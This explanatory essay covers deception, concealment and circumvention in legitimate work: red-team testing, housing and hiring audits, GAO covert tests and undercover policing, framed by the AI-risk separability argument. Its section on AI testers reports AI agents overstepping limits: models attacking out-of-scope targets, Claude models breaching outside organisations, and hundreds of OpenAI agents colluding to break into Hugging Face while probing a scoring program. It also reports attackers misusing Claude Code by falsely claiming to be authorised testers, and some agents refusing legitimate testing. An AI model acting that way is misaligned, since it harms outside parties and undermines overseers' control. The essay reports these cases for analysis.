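# Legitimate work that requires concealment, deception or getting around obstruction

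## What counts as concealment, deception and circumvention at work, and why the count matters

Some legitimate jobs consist partly or wholly of hiding things, misleading people or getting past obstacles. Security testers break into the networks of the companies that hire them. Police officers work under false names for months. A buyer doesn't reveal the most she would pay, and a technician whose booking system has crashed makes the booking another way. Most of this work is legal, and the people who pay for it regard it as ordinary, though a stranger who saw only the act might call much of it dishonest.

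Ethicists have argued for centuries about when concealment, deception and circumvention are permissible. The debate about risks from advanced AI has added a newer reason to study them. If ordinary work seldom requires skill at these things, developers could perhaps build AI systems that do the work but lack the skill, and such systems would struggle to take power from people who resisted them. How reasonable that hope is depends partly on how much work involves hiding, misleading or getting around things. Estimates vary enormously with what is counted, so the terms need to be defined first.

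### Three examples and four kinds of conduct

Concealment is keeping information from someone without causing a false belief by statement or staging. A doctor conceals a patient's diagnosis when the patient's employer calls to ask about it and she declines to discuss it. Almost everyone conceals things daily. *Shedding light on keeping people in the dark* (2020) gives the examples of keeping passwords and credit card numbers from hackers and private messages from eavesdroppers.

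Now suppose the doctor tells the employer that the patient has a bad cold, when the patient has cancer. This is deception, which means intentionally causing a false belief by a lie, a disguise or a misleading act. Deception doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of someone who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief, and someone who wears a police uniform without being a police officer. Deception can also accompany a true statement. Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* (2007) describes a doctor who walks into a hospital room looking cheerful and tells the patient that the test results will be available tomorrow. That is true, but the doctor already has preliminary indications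 that the results are bad, and his cheerful manner deceives the patient.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan drew the line elsewhere in 1977, holding that a person who prevents someone from acquiring a true belief also deceives them. On their view, hiding a section of the newspaper from a housemate would qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the objection, which seems right, that ignorance is different from error, as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Thomas Carson also defines withholding and concealing information separately from deceiving, according to a review of his book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

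The choice of definition makes a very large difference to the count. On Chisholm and Feehan's definition, every payroll clerk who won't disclose a colleague's salary is a deceiver, so nearly all office work counts as involving deception. On the narrower definition, the clerk merely conceals. Silence is still hard to classify, since people can deceive by saying nothing. Intention is probably the sensible test. If the clerk stays silent because she wants her questioner to draw a wrong conclusion, her silence is a misleading act and counts as deception.

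A poker player with a weak hand raises. This is a bluff, a misleading signal about one's own strength, limits or intentions, made to an opponent who expects such signals. If the opponent believes the signal and folds, he has acquired a false belief, so a successful bluff is also a deception. It differs from the false diagnosis because the opponent sat down knowing that some raises are bluffs. (The player also hides her cards from him, which is plain concealment.) Philosophers disagree about whether a verbal bluff is a lie, as when a negotiator falsely says "That is the highest I can go." On one family of definitions, lying requires vouching for the truth of what one says, and nobody vouches for such statements in a negotiation, so the negotiator isn't lying. Roy Sorensen, who holds that lying is just asserting what one does not believe, calls such statements bald-faced lies.

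This dispute doesn't matter much for the count, because whatever one calls bluffing, it takes skill at working out what the opponent believes and how he will read the next move. This is clearest in the double bluff, where someone tells the truth hoping that nobody will believe it. In a joke that was supposedly Freud's favourite, a traveller truthfully tells a companion he is going to Pinsk, and the companion calls him a liar for trying to make him think of Minsk.

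The remaining example is circumvention, which means reaching a goal by a route that avoids an obstacle instead of removing it or asking for its removal. A server has failed, and so has the control panel that engineers normally use to restart it. The engineer logs in through a maintenance connection and restarts the server from there. Her workaround doesn't depend on what anyone believes. She has misled nobody, and she may describe what she did in the incident log an hour later.

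Whether anyone should mind depends on the kind of obstacle. The dead control panel is a fault, an obstacle that nobody intended. If the panel had worked but her manager had withdrawn her access, she would have faced a control, an obstacle that someone placed on purpose to prevent or check an action. She could have typed the same commands in both cases.

### What makes such work legitimate

This work differs from fraud and burglary because it is lawful, the principal (the person or body the worker acts for) has authorised it, and the public knows that the practice exists, even when the particular instance is secret.

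The detailed rules of law tolerate many deceptive practices, including some lies, although the law appears at first to forbid deception quite generally, even where no lie is involved. So a worker can't tell what is lawful from the general principle that one shouldn't deceive, and has to know the rules of her trade.

Authorisation is permission, from someone entitled to give it, for acts that would otherwise be wrongful. Its scope is the targets, methods and times it covers. The target is whoever or whatever the worker deceives, conceals something from or gets around. Sometimes the target is the principal itself, as when a firm pays for an attack on its own network. More often the two are different, and the principal's permission isn't enough by itself, because a client has no general right to authorise lies to strangers.

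The philosopher Sissela Bok set out the best-known publicity test in *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978). As Fullinwider explains her reasoning, everyone benefits enormously from living among people who mostly tell the truth, and the liar wants that benefit without doing her part to maintain it. This creates a strong presumption against lying. The presumption can be overridden, but the liar is badly placed to judge when, because she finds good reasons for her own lies far too easily. The person lied to is no better placed, since he will hardly ever concede that the lie had any justification.

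Bok therefore asks anyone considering a lie to look for truthful alternatives, weigh the harms and benefits (including the harm to truth-telling in general), and then try the reasoning on other people, including some who don't share the would-be liar's outlook and allegiances. The lie is justified if a reasonable public, actual or imagined, would accept it and the reasons for it. Professions can use the test as well as individuals. *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, a version for counsellors, treats lying as a last resort and asks counsellors to consider how the public would react if it knew.

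One of Bok's cases shows how the test applies to a job. A headhunter invents unflattering rumours about her candidates ("I hear Smith doesn't get along well with her colleagues") and watches how their referees respond. She is proud of the method, and it may well produce better information for her clients. Fullinwider points out that a rumour can lose a candidate a promotion even when the referee denies it, and that the headhunter would surely object if someone did the same to her. He doesn't think her objection would settle the matter, because there may be impersonal reasons in favour of the method, and he leaves the verdict to his imagined public.

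Bok asks for more than public knowledge of a practice. Everyone knows that telephone fraud exists, but that doesn't make it acceptable. The weaker condition of public knowledge is easier to check and is enough for a first sorting of jobs, but Bok's question still has to be answered when people know about a practice and dispute it.

Her test also has to apply to the practice rather than to each instance, or it would forbid all secret work. An undercover officer can't seek public approval before each meeting, but a legislature can debate beforehand whether officers may work under false names and within what limits. Bok held much the same view of governments. She thought the only deceptive practices justifiable in a democracy were those that people can openly debate and consent to in advance. The underlying idea, that moral rules must be fit for public acknowledgement, is older than her book.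 *Publicity in morality* (2010) describes it as now associated mostly with John Rawls, who traced it back through Kurt Baier to Kant.

### The separability argument

None of these conditions changes the skills the work requires. A tester under contract needs the same skill with locks as a burglar, and keeps that skill after the contract ends.

In the debate on AI risk, power-seeking means an AI system's gaining or keeping power in ways its designers did not intend. If people noticed and resisted, the system would have to get the better of them, and for that it would draw on skills such as hacking, persuasion and avoiding detection. These are component abilities, and they overlap heavily with the skills of the tester, the undercover officer and the negotiator. The hope that developers could leave them out rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

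1. To take power against resistance, an AI system needs certain component abilities.
2. Most economically valuable work does not need those abilities.
3. If some work does not need an ability, developers can build a system that does the work and lacks the ability.
4. So developers can build systems that do most valuable work and could not take power against resistance.

Separability here means the claim that an AI system can be economically useful without the component abilities. Premise 3 is a claim about engineering and could be false, but it is easy to leave unstated because it sounds like a truism.

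The number of jobs that need the component abilities bears on premise 2, and on what the word "most" excludes. Developers could build special systems for these jobs and guard them closely if only a few recognisable occupations were involved. But if thousands of occupations each need the abilities a little, there is no small group to restrict such systems to, even if the total amount of hacking and bluffing is the same.

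The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a careful version of the idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He took the risk seriously, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% and raising it to more than 10% a year later. He worries about systems that plan using models of the world, understand what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some task that confers real power. He considers several ways of keeping such systems from seeking power, including limiting what they are good at.

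Carlsmith observes that automating many kinds of tasks doesn't require a single system that can do all of them, since developers could build a specialised system for each. His example is a system skilled at a specific kind of scientific research but not at hacking, social persuasion, investing or military strategy. Such a system seems to him much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer.

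Part of his reasoning is that people can more easily anticipate and correct the behaviour of a less capable system. Another part concerns incentives. He imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who cares only about his own money. This works well enough, because Bob has no access to the company bank account and would probably get caught if he stole. But these safeguards depend on Bob lacking certain abilities. If he were better at hacking, he might get into the account anyway, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the threat of getting caught would deter him less.

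Specialisation is also commercially attractive. A phone's torch and camera are worse than the best dedicated ones, human economies rely on division of labour, and developers can probably fit an AI system to one task far more closely than anyone can fit a person.

Carlsmith then gives reasons why general systems may win out anyway. Employers value some people for their range, from chief executives to good personal assistants. A specialised system adapts poorly when the task changes, as a factory robot does when the firm redesigns the product. Many separate systems take more resources to build and store than one, and they are awkward to coordinate. One assistant is easier to use than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. If someone coordinates the separate systems well, the collection may behave like a single general agent, which defeats the purpose of keeping them specialised.

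He also doubts that the available techniques favour narrow systems. His example in 2021 was GPT-3, which OpenAI first trained to predict all kinds of text and then adapted to particular jobs such as coding. For tasks like designing a good railway system, there may be too little data to train a specialist directly, and a generalist that learns quickly may be the only practical option. Whatever level of capability turns out to be safe, developers will have strong incentives to exceed it.

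All of that casts doubt on premise 3. Carlsmith's view that a specialised system can be very dangerous also casts doubt on premise 1. A system that is good only at hacking could copy itself widely, and one that is good only at science could design a new virus. Scientific research is also on his list of tasks that confer power. So the cancer researcher in his example is safer without the other skills but should not be called safe, and there may be no fixed set of component abilities that every route to power requires.

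### Three things "needs" can mean

Premise 2 turns on the word "need", and people use it of jobs in at least three ways.

Sometimes the job itself is to defeat an opponent. A penetration tester, for example, attacks a computer system at its owner's request. The client is paying for a break-in and a report on how it happened, so the job can't be done without the ability to break in.

In many more jobs, workers use the ability now and then. A school's business manager spends most of her year on budgets and repairs, and one afternoon haggling with a cleaning contractor. If she couldn't bluff, the school would pay slightly more for cleaning, or a colleague would take that meeting. Whether her job "needs" bluffing depends on how much loss an employer will accept, which varies between employers.

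Sometimes the ability comes with general competence, whether or not anyone uses it. The engineer who restarted the server had to know which machines accept commands from which others, which accounts carry which permissions, and what the logs record. An intruder needs to know the same things. Her job description doesn't mention breaking into systems, and she may never have considered it, but she could probably make a fair attempt. Removing that ability would also remove much of what makes her good at restarting servers.

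Carlsmith, writing about planning and strategic awareness rather than hacking or deceit, thinks that people have a poor record when they argue that an AI system will need a capability because humans use it for the same task. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage with much less understanding of what is going on around them than one might have expected. So the fact that human negotiators bluff doesn't show that a useful negotiating system must. But Carlsmith also thinks that capabilities can arise as unintended by-products in sufficiently sophisticated systems, and that they can then be hard to prevent.

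The argument is easy to get wrong if one switches between these meanings of "need". If "need" refers only to jobs where the work is to beat an opponent, premise 2 is easy to believe, since most people are not spies or penetration testers. But premise 3 becomes doubtful, because server maintenance involves no opponent and may still require knowledge that also makes a person able to break in. If a job instead "needs" every ability that comes with doing it competently, premise 3 is close to true by definition, but premise 2 becomes doubtful.

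Each case also needs different evidence. Job titles and contracts show fairly well where beating an opponent is the deliverable. Identifying occasional use would require looking at the tasks within jobs, which is slower and leaves more to judgement. Even a careful count of human jobs could not show whether an AI system good at maintaining servers would also be good at breaking into them. To find that out, someone would have to try building a system that could do one but not the other.

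## Security testers hired to break in

Penetration testers normally look for weak points, often in one system at a time. In a red team test, the testers imitate a particular sort of attacker and target the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, without the defenders' knowledge. They need to be good at breaking in, and usually also at avoiding notice and misleading people.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires certain financial firms to undergo such attacks, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how each test must run. The rules apply to systemically important banks, clearing houses, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, unless the supervising authority decides a particular firm doesn't warrant a test.

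### A covert test from start to finish

The authority starts the process by notifying the firm. Within three months the firm must name someone to lead the test from the inside and choose a code name for it. Within six months it must submit a scope document, which lists all the firm's critical or important functions, explains why each is in or out of the test, and identifies the computer systems behind those that are in. The document also describes the "flags", the objectives the testers will try to reach. The firm's management body and the authority must both approve the document.

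A small group of staff, called the control team, manages the test. Apart from them, only the management body, the testers, the authority and a threat intelligence company may know about it. The regulation defines the blue team, in part, as defenders who are unaware of the test. The control team must consult the authority's test managers before involving any blue team members.

The threat intelligence company studies who might want to attack the firm and what an attacker could find out about it, which typically takes about four weeks. It then proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. The scenarios must include an interruption of service, a corruption of data and a leak of confidential information. At most one of the selected scenarios may be based on a speculative future threat.

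An outside team of testers normally needs a manager with at least five years of experience and two more testers with at least two years each. The team's skills must include getting into buildings and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information. Their plan sets out which methods they may and may not use, and the ethical limits on manipulating staff.

The testers then spend at least twelve weeks attacking the live systems that customers depend on. They report to the control team and the test managers at least once a week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. This is reasonable because a real attacker may have far longer than twelve weeks, and the firm also needs to know what would happen once an attacker was inside.

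Suppose an analyst notices something odd in the fifth week of a test and raises the alarm. The control team has to contain the response if it escalates, and propose a way to continue the test in secret, which the test managers must validate. It may tell the analyst about the test if there are strong reasons and the test managers agree. If it doesn't tell her colleagues, it may have to give them another explanation for what she saw, which would be deception as well as concealment.

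Under the regulation, the head of the control team "may suspend" a test that threatens data, assets or critical services, but does not have to. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the test can continue as a limited exercise in which testers and defenders work together. The testers may not intentionally compromise the continuity of a critical function, destroy equipment without authorisation or add systems that are out of scope. Afterwards they must remove any back doors and malware they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

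After the active phase, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write up what they did. The defenders then write their own report, going through the attack step by step and listing what they detected, with log entries as evidence. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both sides replay it together. They also hold a joint exercise on the weaknesses the test exposed and on anything the testers didn't get to try. The firm must then analyse the cause of each shortcoming and plan how to fix it.

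The European Commission justifies the secrecy on the grounds that security staff who knew of a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would alter the outcome. An announced test can still reveal a weak lock, but it can't show whether, on a normal day, the person on duty would notice someone opening it, how long she would take to ring a colleague, or whether the colleague would believe her.

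However, only the particular test is secret. The regulation is public, so anyone in a large bank's security department can read that such tests happen, and people can debate the practice in advance, as Bok's test requires.

### The arrests in Dallas County

A bank that tests its own security can usually find out which systems it has the right to attack. In Iowa in 2019, two testers went to jail because nobody had settled whether their client had the right to authorize a break-in at a courthouse.

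Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a Colorado security company. Iowa's state court administration had hired Coalfire to test its computer networks and buildings, and the physical tests covered five locations, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that the contract allowed the men to impersonate staff and contractors, use false pretences to get in and follow employees through doors, but not to force doors open or subvert alarms. It also allowed them to pick locks. The contract provided for the court administration to approve tests outside the hours of 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and court officials knew of no request for approval, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), the official summary of a hearing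 three weeks after the arrests.

After midnight on 11 September the two men entered the Dallas County Courthouse and set off an alarm. They waited for the police, as their procedure required, and showed the deputies a letter that described the job and listed state employees who could vouch for them. The deputies made some calls and seemed satisfied. According to the testers' lawyer, six officers had told the men they were free to go before Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*).

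Leonard arrested them. They had used a tool to get through the front door, which he took as a breach of the ban on forcing doors. He also said they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One contact on the letter hadn't answered the phone, and another had said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. They spent most of a day in jail on charges of burglary and possessing burglary tools, with bail set at $100,000.

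Part of the dispute was about what the contract allowed. Coalfire had worked for the courts under a 2015 contract, when its testers came during business hours and stayed in areas that the courts controlled. Court officials said they had expected the same again. The Associated Press (2019) reported from the hearing that court staff thought the men had exceeded a contract meant to test electronic access to records. But Coalfire had drafted the 2019 contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. The Associated Press (2019) later reported that a law firm hired by the courts to investigate found the wording ambiguous and the supervision poor, but found no ill intent on either side.

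The other part was about who could consent. The county owned the courthouse, the sheriff guarded it, and county offices with no connection to the courts occupied some of it. According to the training organisation SANS (2026), Leonard held that the state's court administration had no authority to permit after-hours entry to a county building. The law firm thought the courts could probably manage security in the parts of the building they oversaw, but found it unclear whether that authority extended beyond courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

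A clearer contract could have settled the hours and the tools, but not ownership, because a tenant can't consent to a break-in on the landlord's behalf. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had assumed a courthouse belonged to the court system it was working for. Court officials had told Coalfire in 2015 that they didn't control the courthouses, but perhaps nobody repeated this in 2019.

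Keeping the test secret from the local police made matters worse. McAndrew said that the client hadn't wanted Coalfire to tell them beforehand. Diaz, like the European Commission, explains such secrecy by saying that a warning would undermine the test. But an officer who answers a courthouse alarm at night has to assume that the intruder is a criminal, and could hurt someone. Officials from two other law enforcement agencies told the senators much the same. A bank's control team exists partly to stop a response from escalating. The nearest equivalent in Dallas County was a list of phone numbers, and the people who answered disagreed about what they had authorised.

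Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. By then Iowa's chief justice had banned physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers, and had ordered that a lawyer review every contract and that sheriffs have a say. McAndrew said that Coalfire would probably insist in future on telling the police in advance, at least for public buildings. These precautions are sensible, but they leave less to test, since burglars may break in after hours.

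In 2021 the two men sued the county and the sheriff on claims including false arrest, malicious prosecution and defamation. The county settled for $600,000 in January 2026, days before the trial. The defendants paid in return for a release and the dismissal of the suit, so the case ended without a trial to decide whose permission the testers had needed. The settlement therefore doesn't quite confirm that their work was authorised, although De Mercurio and Wynn say it does.

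Testers still disagree about what to learn from the case. Chris Nickerson, who runs a rival firm, blamed Coalfire for poor planning and bad contracts. SANS published several commentators' views after the settlement. One thought that Coalfire had done what everyone in the trade had learned to do, and advised testers to check that whoever grants permission has the authority to do so. Another thought that testers should never work in secret, even if this made their tests less effective. That would rule out the tests that EU law requires.

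### Decoys

Defenders also use deception. A honeypot is a computer that looks like part of the organisation's network but does no real work. Employees have no reason to use it, so anyone who connects to it is probably an intruder or a tester, and the defenders can watch what that person does. They can plant false passwords and documents for the same purpose. In the 1980s Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, invented files about a missile-defence project to keep a hacker connected long enough to trace the call, as he recounts in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989). Decoys need the network owner's permission but hardly the intruder's, since the intruder has no right to be there. Making a good decoy requires knowing what an intruder would find convincing, and intruders need much the same knowledge about defenders.

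### AI systems as testers

AI systems can now do much of the technical part of this work. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten human professionals and several AI agents test the security of a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. An agent here is an AI model with software that lets it use tools and work through a task by itself. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to as many sub-agents as it needs, and a separate component that checks findings before submitting them.

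Testers earned points for each weakness they found, and these were added up. Each weakness was worth between 1 point (informative) and 8 points (critical) for severity, plus points based on how hard it was to detect (*D*) and exploit (*E*). Exploiting the weakness added *D* + *E*, while only confirming that it existed added *D* − 0.2*E*. The researchers say this departs from ordinary practice, which favours weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

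| Tester | Rank of 15 | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS doesn't seem to owe its second place to the formula, since it also came second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. It cost $59 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a human professional. A cheaper version, which could run for about $18 an hour, came seventh.

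ARTEMIS could investigate many machines at once, whereas one human tester noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also got into an old server that the humans gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load its pages. But ARTEMIS handled graphical interfaces badly and reported more nonexistent weaknesses than the humans did. It also tended to submit a minor finding and move on, missing a serious one on the same machine. When the researchers gave it hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once, which suggests it was worse at spotting weaknesses than at exploiting them.

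Second place out of fifteen is impressive, but this test differed from the one a European bank has to run. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked, so nobody had to avoid detection. Deceiving people wasn't part of the test either, because the rules prohibited phishing and other social engineering. Each tester also had about ten hours of active work, while most penetration tests take a week or two. The study is therefore good evidence about breaking in but almost none about the rest of a red team's work. It also used models from 2025, and stronger ones have followed.

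Lin and colleagues kept their agents within scope by having someone watch every session, with three separate ways to shut an agent down. They saw no agent go outside the permitted networks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and MAPTA, a specialised security agent, refused the task. ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models and met no refusals. The researchers attributed the difference to the surrounding software and instructions.

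Those refusals hinder legitimate testers, but attackers also pose as testers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it judged to be working for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The operators had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were carrying out defensive tests, but no target had authorised the work. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and brought in the authorities.

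A false claim of authorisation works because authorised testers and real intruders take much the same technical steps. The deputies in Iowa also had to judge whether two strangers in a dark courthouse were authorised, but they had a letter and could ring the people named in it. A model that has only the text of a request can't check the claim that way.

An AI system with genuine authorisation may still exceed it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment, without OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside the scope, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The simulated attacks harmed nobody, but a human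 tester who went out of scope as often as Astra did would soon lose their clients.

In other tests the targets were real. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Malware from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic had meant to authorise attacks within its tests, and could not authorise attacks on anyone else. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

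The largest case also happened that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face, unlike Dallas County, had no contract with anyone about the test. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then moved to contain them, and afterwards paused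 part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

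## Investigators and testers who hide who they are

A bank that undergoes a red team test has agreed to be misled, but a landlord suspected of turning away Black tenants can't be asked to agree without spoiling the test. He is unlikely to admit anything in an interview, and he will probably offer whatever he has to a caller he knows is from a fair housing group. The people he turns away can't easily detect the discrimination either, because someone who is told that a flat has gone doesn't know whether the next caller, who is white, got the same answer.

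The investigator conceals her purpose. She usually also has to deceive the landlord by giving a false one, because the landlord will ask why she is moving and what she earns.

### A paired housing test

A fair housing organisation picks two people who are alike in age, sex and manner but differ in race, and gives each of them an invented job, income and household. The minority tester's finances are often slightly better, so that a landlord can't cite them as the reason for a refusal. The testers approach the same landlord separately, a short time apart, about the same advertisement. They ask what is available, what it costs and when they can see it. They don't discuss the visits with each other, and each writes an account straight afterwards. A coordinator then compares the two accounts.

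A single difference in treatment proves little, since somebody may have taken the flat between the visits. Organisations therefore repeat the test on a landlord they suspect, and researchers measuring a whole market run thousands of tests. Margery Turner and colleagues ran more than 8,000 in 28 metropolitan areas for the US housing department's *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (2013). Agents told Black renters about roughly 11% fewer homes than equally qualified white renters. The agents seldom refused to meet anyone, so most of those Black renters would have seen no reason to complain.

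The best-known legal case about testers began in the suburbs of Richmond, Virginia. Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, worked for a group called Housing Opportunities Made Equal. According to Quimbee's *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman*, they asked separately about apartments in two complexes owned by Havens Realty, which told Coleman it had no vacancies and told Willis it had some. When they sued, the obvious objection was that Coleman had lost nothing, because she had never wanted an apartment and may well have expected the lie.

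In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court let Coleman, a tester, sue over a lie about available housing. Barth (1982), in *Civil Rights*, summarised the ruling as giving testers who are told such lies standing under section 804(d) of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids telling any person, because of race, that an available home is unavailable. The Court read the section as giving everyone a right to truthful information about housing, so the lie injured Coleman whether or not she planned to rent. Willis, another tester, couldn't sue on the same ground because Havens had told him the truth.

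I think most people would accept this lopsided result on reflection. Coleman misled Havens about her intentions and Havens misled her about its apartments, but only Havens had broken the law. How far the reasoning extends beyond housing is less settled. In 2023 the Court took up the case of a disabled woman who checked hotel websites for accessibility information without meaning to book, but dismissed the case as moot.

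### Invented applicants

Employers are harder to test in person, because interviews take time and no two people interview alike, so researchers send written applications instead. In the largest such experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They aimed to find up to 125 vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and sent up to eight applications per vacancy, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively white ones. They assigned the names and other characteristics at random, then recorded which applicants the employer contacted.

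A distinctively Black name lowered an applicant's chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9%. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected about 5% of those identifications to be wrong. Men and women were contacted at about the same rate on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

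This would have been hard to show with an open study of hiring records, because real applicants differ in ways the records don't capture. The experiment is also limited, because it measured contacts rather than job offers and a name may suggest social class as well as race.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, invents applicants to find out whether public bodies check what people tell them. GAO's report *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes four people its investigators made up, with Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. In October 2024 the investigators used these identities to apply for subsidised health insurance through the federal marketplace, twice online and twice by telephone through brokers. The two online applicants failed the identity check, as GAO expected, because they had no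 credit history to answer questions about. They passed after sending counterfeit documents. The brokers' systems flagged the other two numbers as unverified, so the brokers rang the marketplace's call centre and got the applications through.

All four applicants got fully subsidised cover, at a cost of about $2,350 a month. In one case the marketplace wrote to confirm the applicant's income based on documents that GAO had never sent. GAO then sought cover for 20 invented people for 2025, and 18 were still covered that September. The results show that a fairly ordinary fraud could succeed. They are preliminary, and GAO warns that they don't generalise to all enrolments, so they can't be used to estimate how many real enrolments are fraudulent.

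A later GAO test used a random sample large enough to generalise from. Between January and March 2026, investigators posed as a patient covered by TRICARE, the US military's health programme, and rang more than 400 providers listed in its two regional directories. GAO's *Defense Health Care*, published that November, estimates that a patient could book a first appointment with fewer than 35% of the providers listed in either region. One listed number reached a post office. The agency that runs TRICARE had relied on its contractors' self-reported data and had missed the scale of the problem.

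Callers don't need a disguise to discover that a phone number reaches a post office, but a receptionist who knows that an auditor is calling might find an appointment that a patient would never have got. The US Labor Department used covert calls on a larger scale to check employers' health plans, ringing more than 27,000 providers in 27 networks. It found that 36% of the directory information was wrong, according to Infobae's *El Departamento de Trabajo de Estados Unidos advirtió que los seguros de* (2026). Two thirds of the medical and surgical providers couldn't be reached, weren't in the network, or couldn't see a new patient within 30 days.

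GAO also posed as invented requesters, such as a private attorney, to ask the armed forces for personnel records. It sent 26 requests, some with deliberate flaws. Glenn (2026), in *GAO covertly tested 26 requests for service members' records from the Pentagon*, reported that the services processed 18 and that the Army answered a request with missing details by releasing personal information it should have blacked out.

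Most of the skill in these tests goes into the design, such as making two applicants equally attractive or working out which documents an official will ask for. The lying takes little talent. A caller who follows a script for five minutes only has to sound ordinary, and a researcher who sends thousands of résumés speaks to the employer only to decline an interview, if at all.

### Police officers under false names

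An undercover police officer may have to keep up a false identity for years among people who would cut him off or hurt him if they found out. He has to improvise, remember what he has told everyone, and win people's trust. He can also cause the crime he is supposed to detect.

In 1984 Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines of photographs of naked boys, a few months before Congress made it illegal to do so. Postal inspectors found his name on a mailing list, and over the next 26 months two government agencies wrote to him through five invented organisations and an invented pen pal. Some of the letters presented buying such material as a stand against censorship. In 1987 he ordered an illegal magazine from one of these fronts, and the police arrested him. They found no sign in his house that he had been buying illegal material elsewhere.

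In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four. When the government has induced a crime, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was disposed to commit it before agents approached him. The majority thought that Jacobson's earlier, legal order showed an interest in such pictures but not a willingness to break the law to get them. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that the government had offered him illegal material only twice and that he had ordered it both times.

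The ruling still allows agents to pose as dealers and pen pals, provided they catch people who were ready to offend and don't create that readiness. This is hard to check afterwards, because the only evidence of what someone would have done without the letters may be what he did after receiving them.

Officers and informants may also have to commit crimes, if only by belonging to a banned group. In the UK, the Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021 allows certain public bodies to authorise this in advance, which makes the conduct lawful. These bodies include the police and the intelligence agencies, as well as the Food Standards Agency and the Gambling Commission. An authorisation must be proportionate and necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime or disorder, or for the country's economic well-being. The official who grants it must also consider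 whether the same aim could be achieved without committing a crime.

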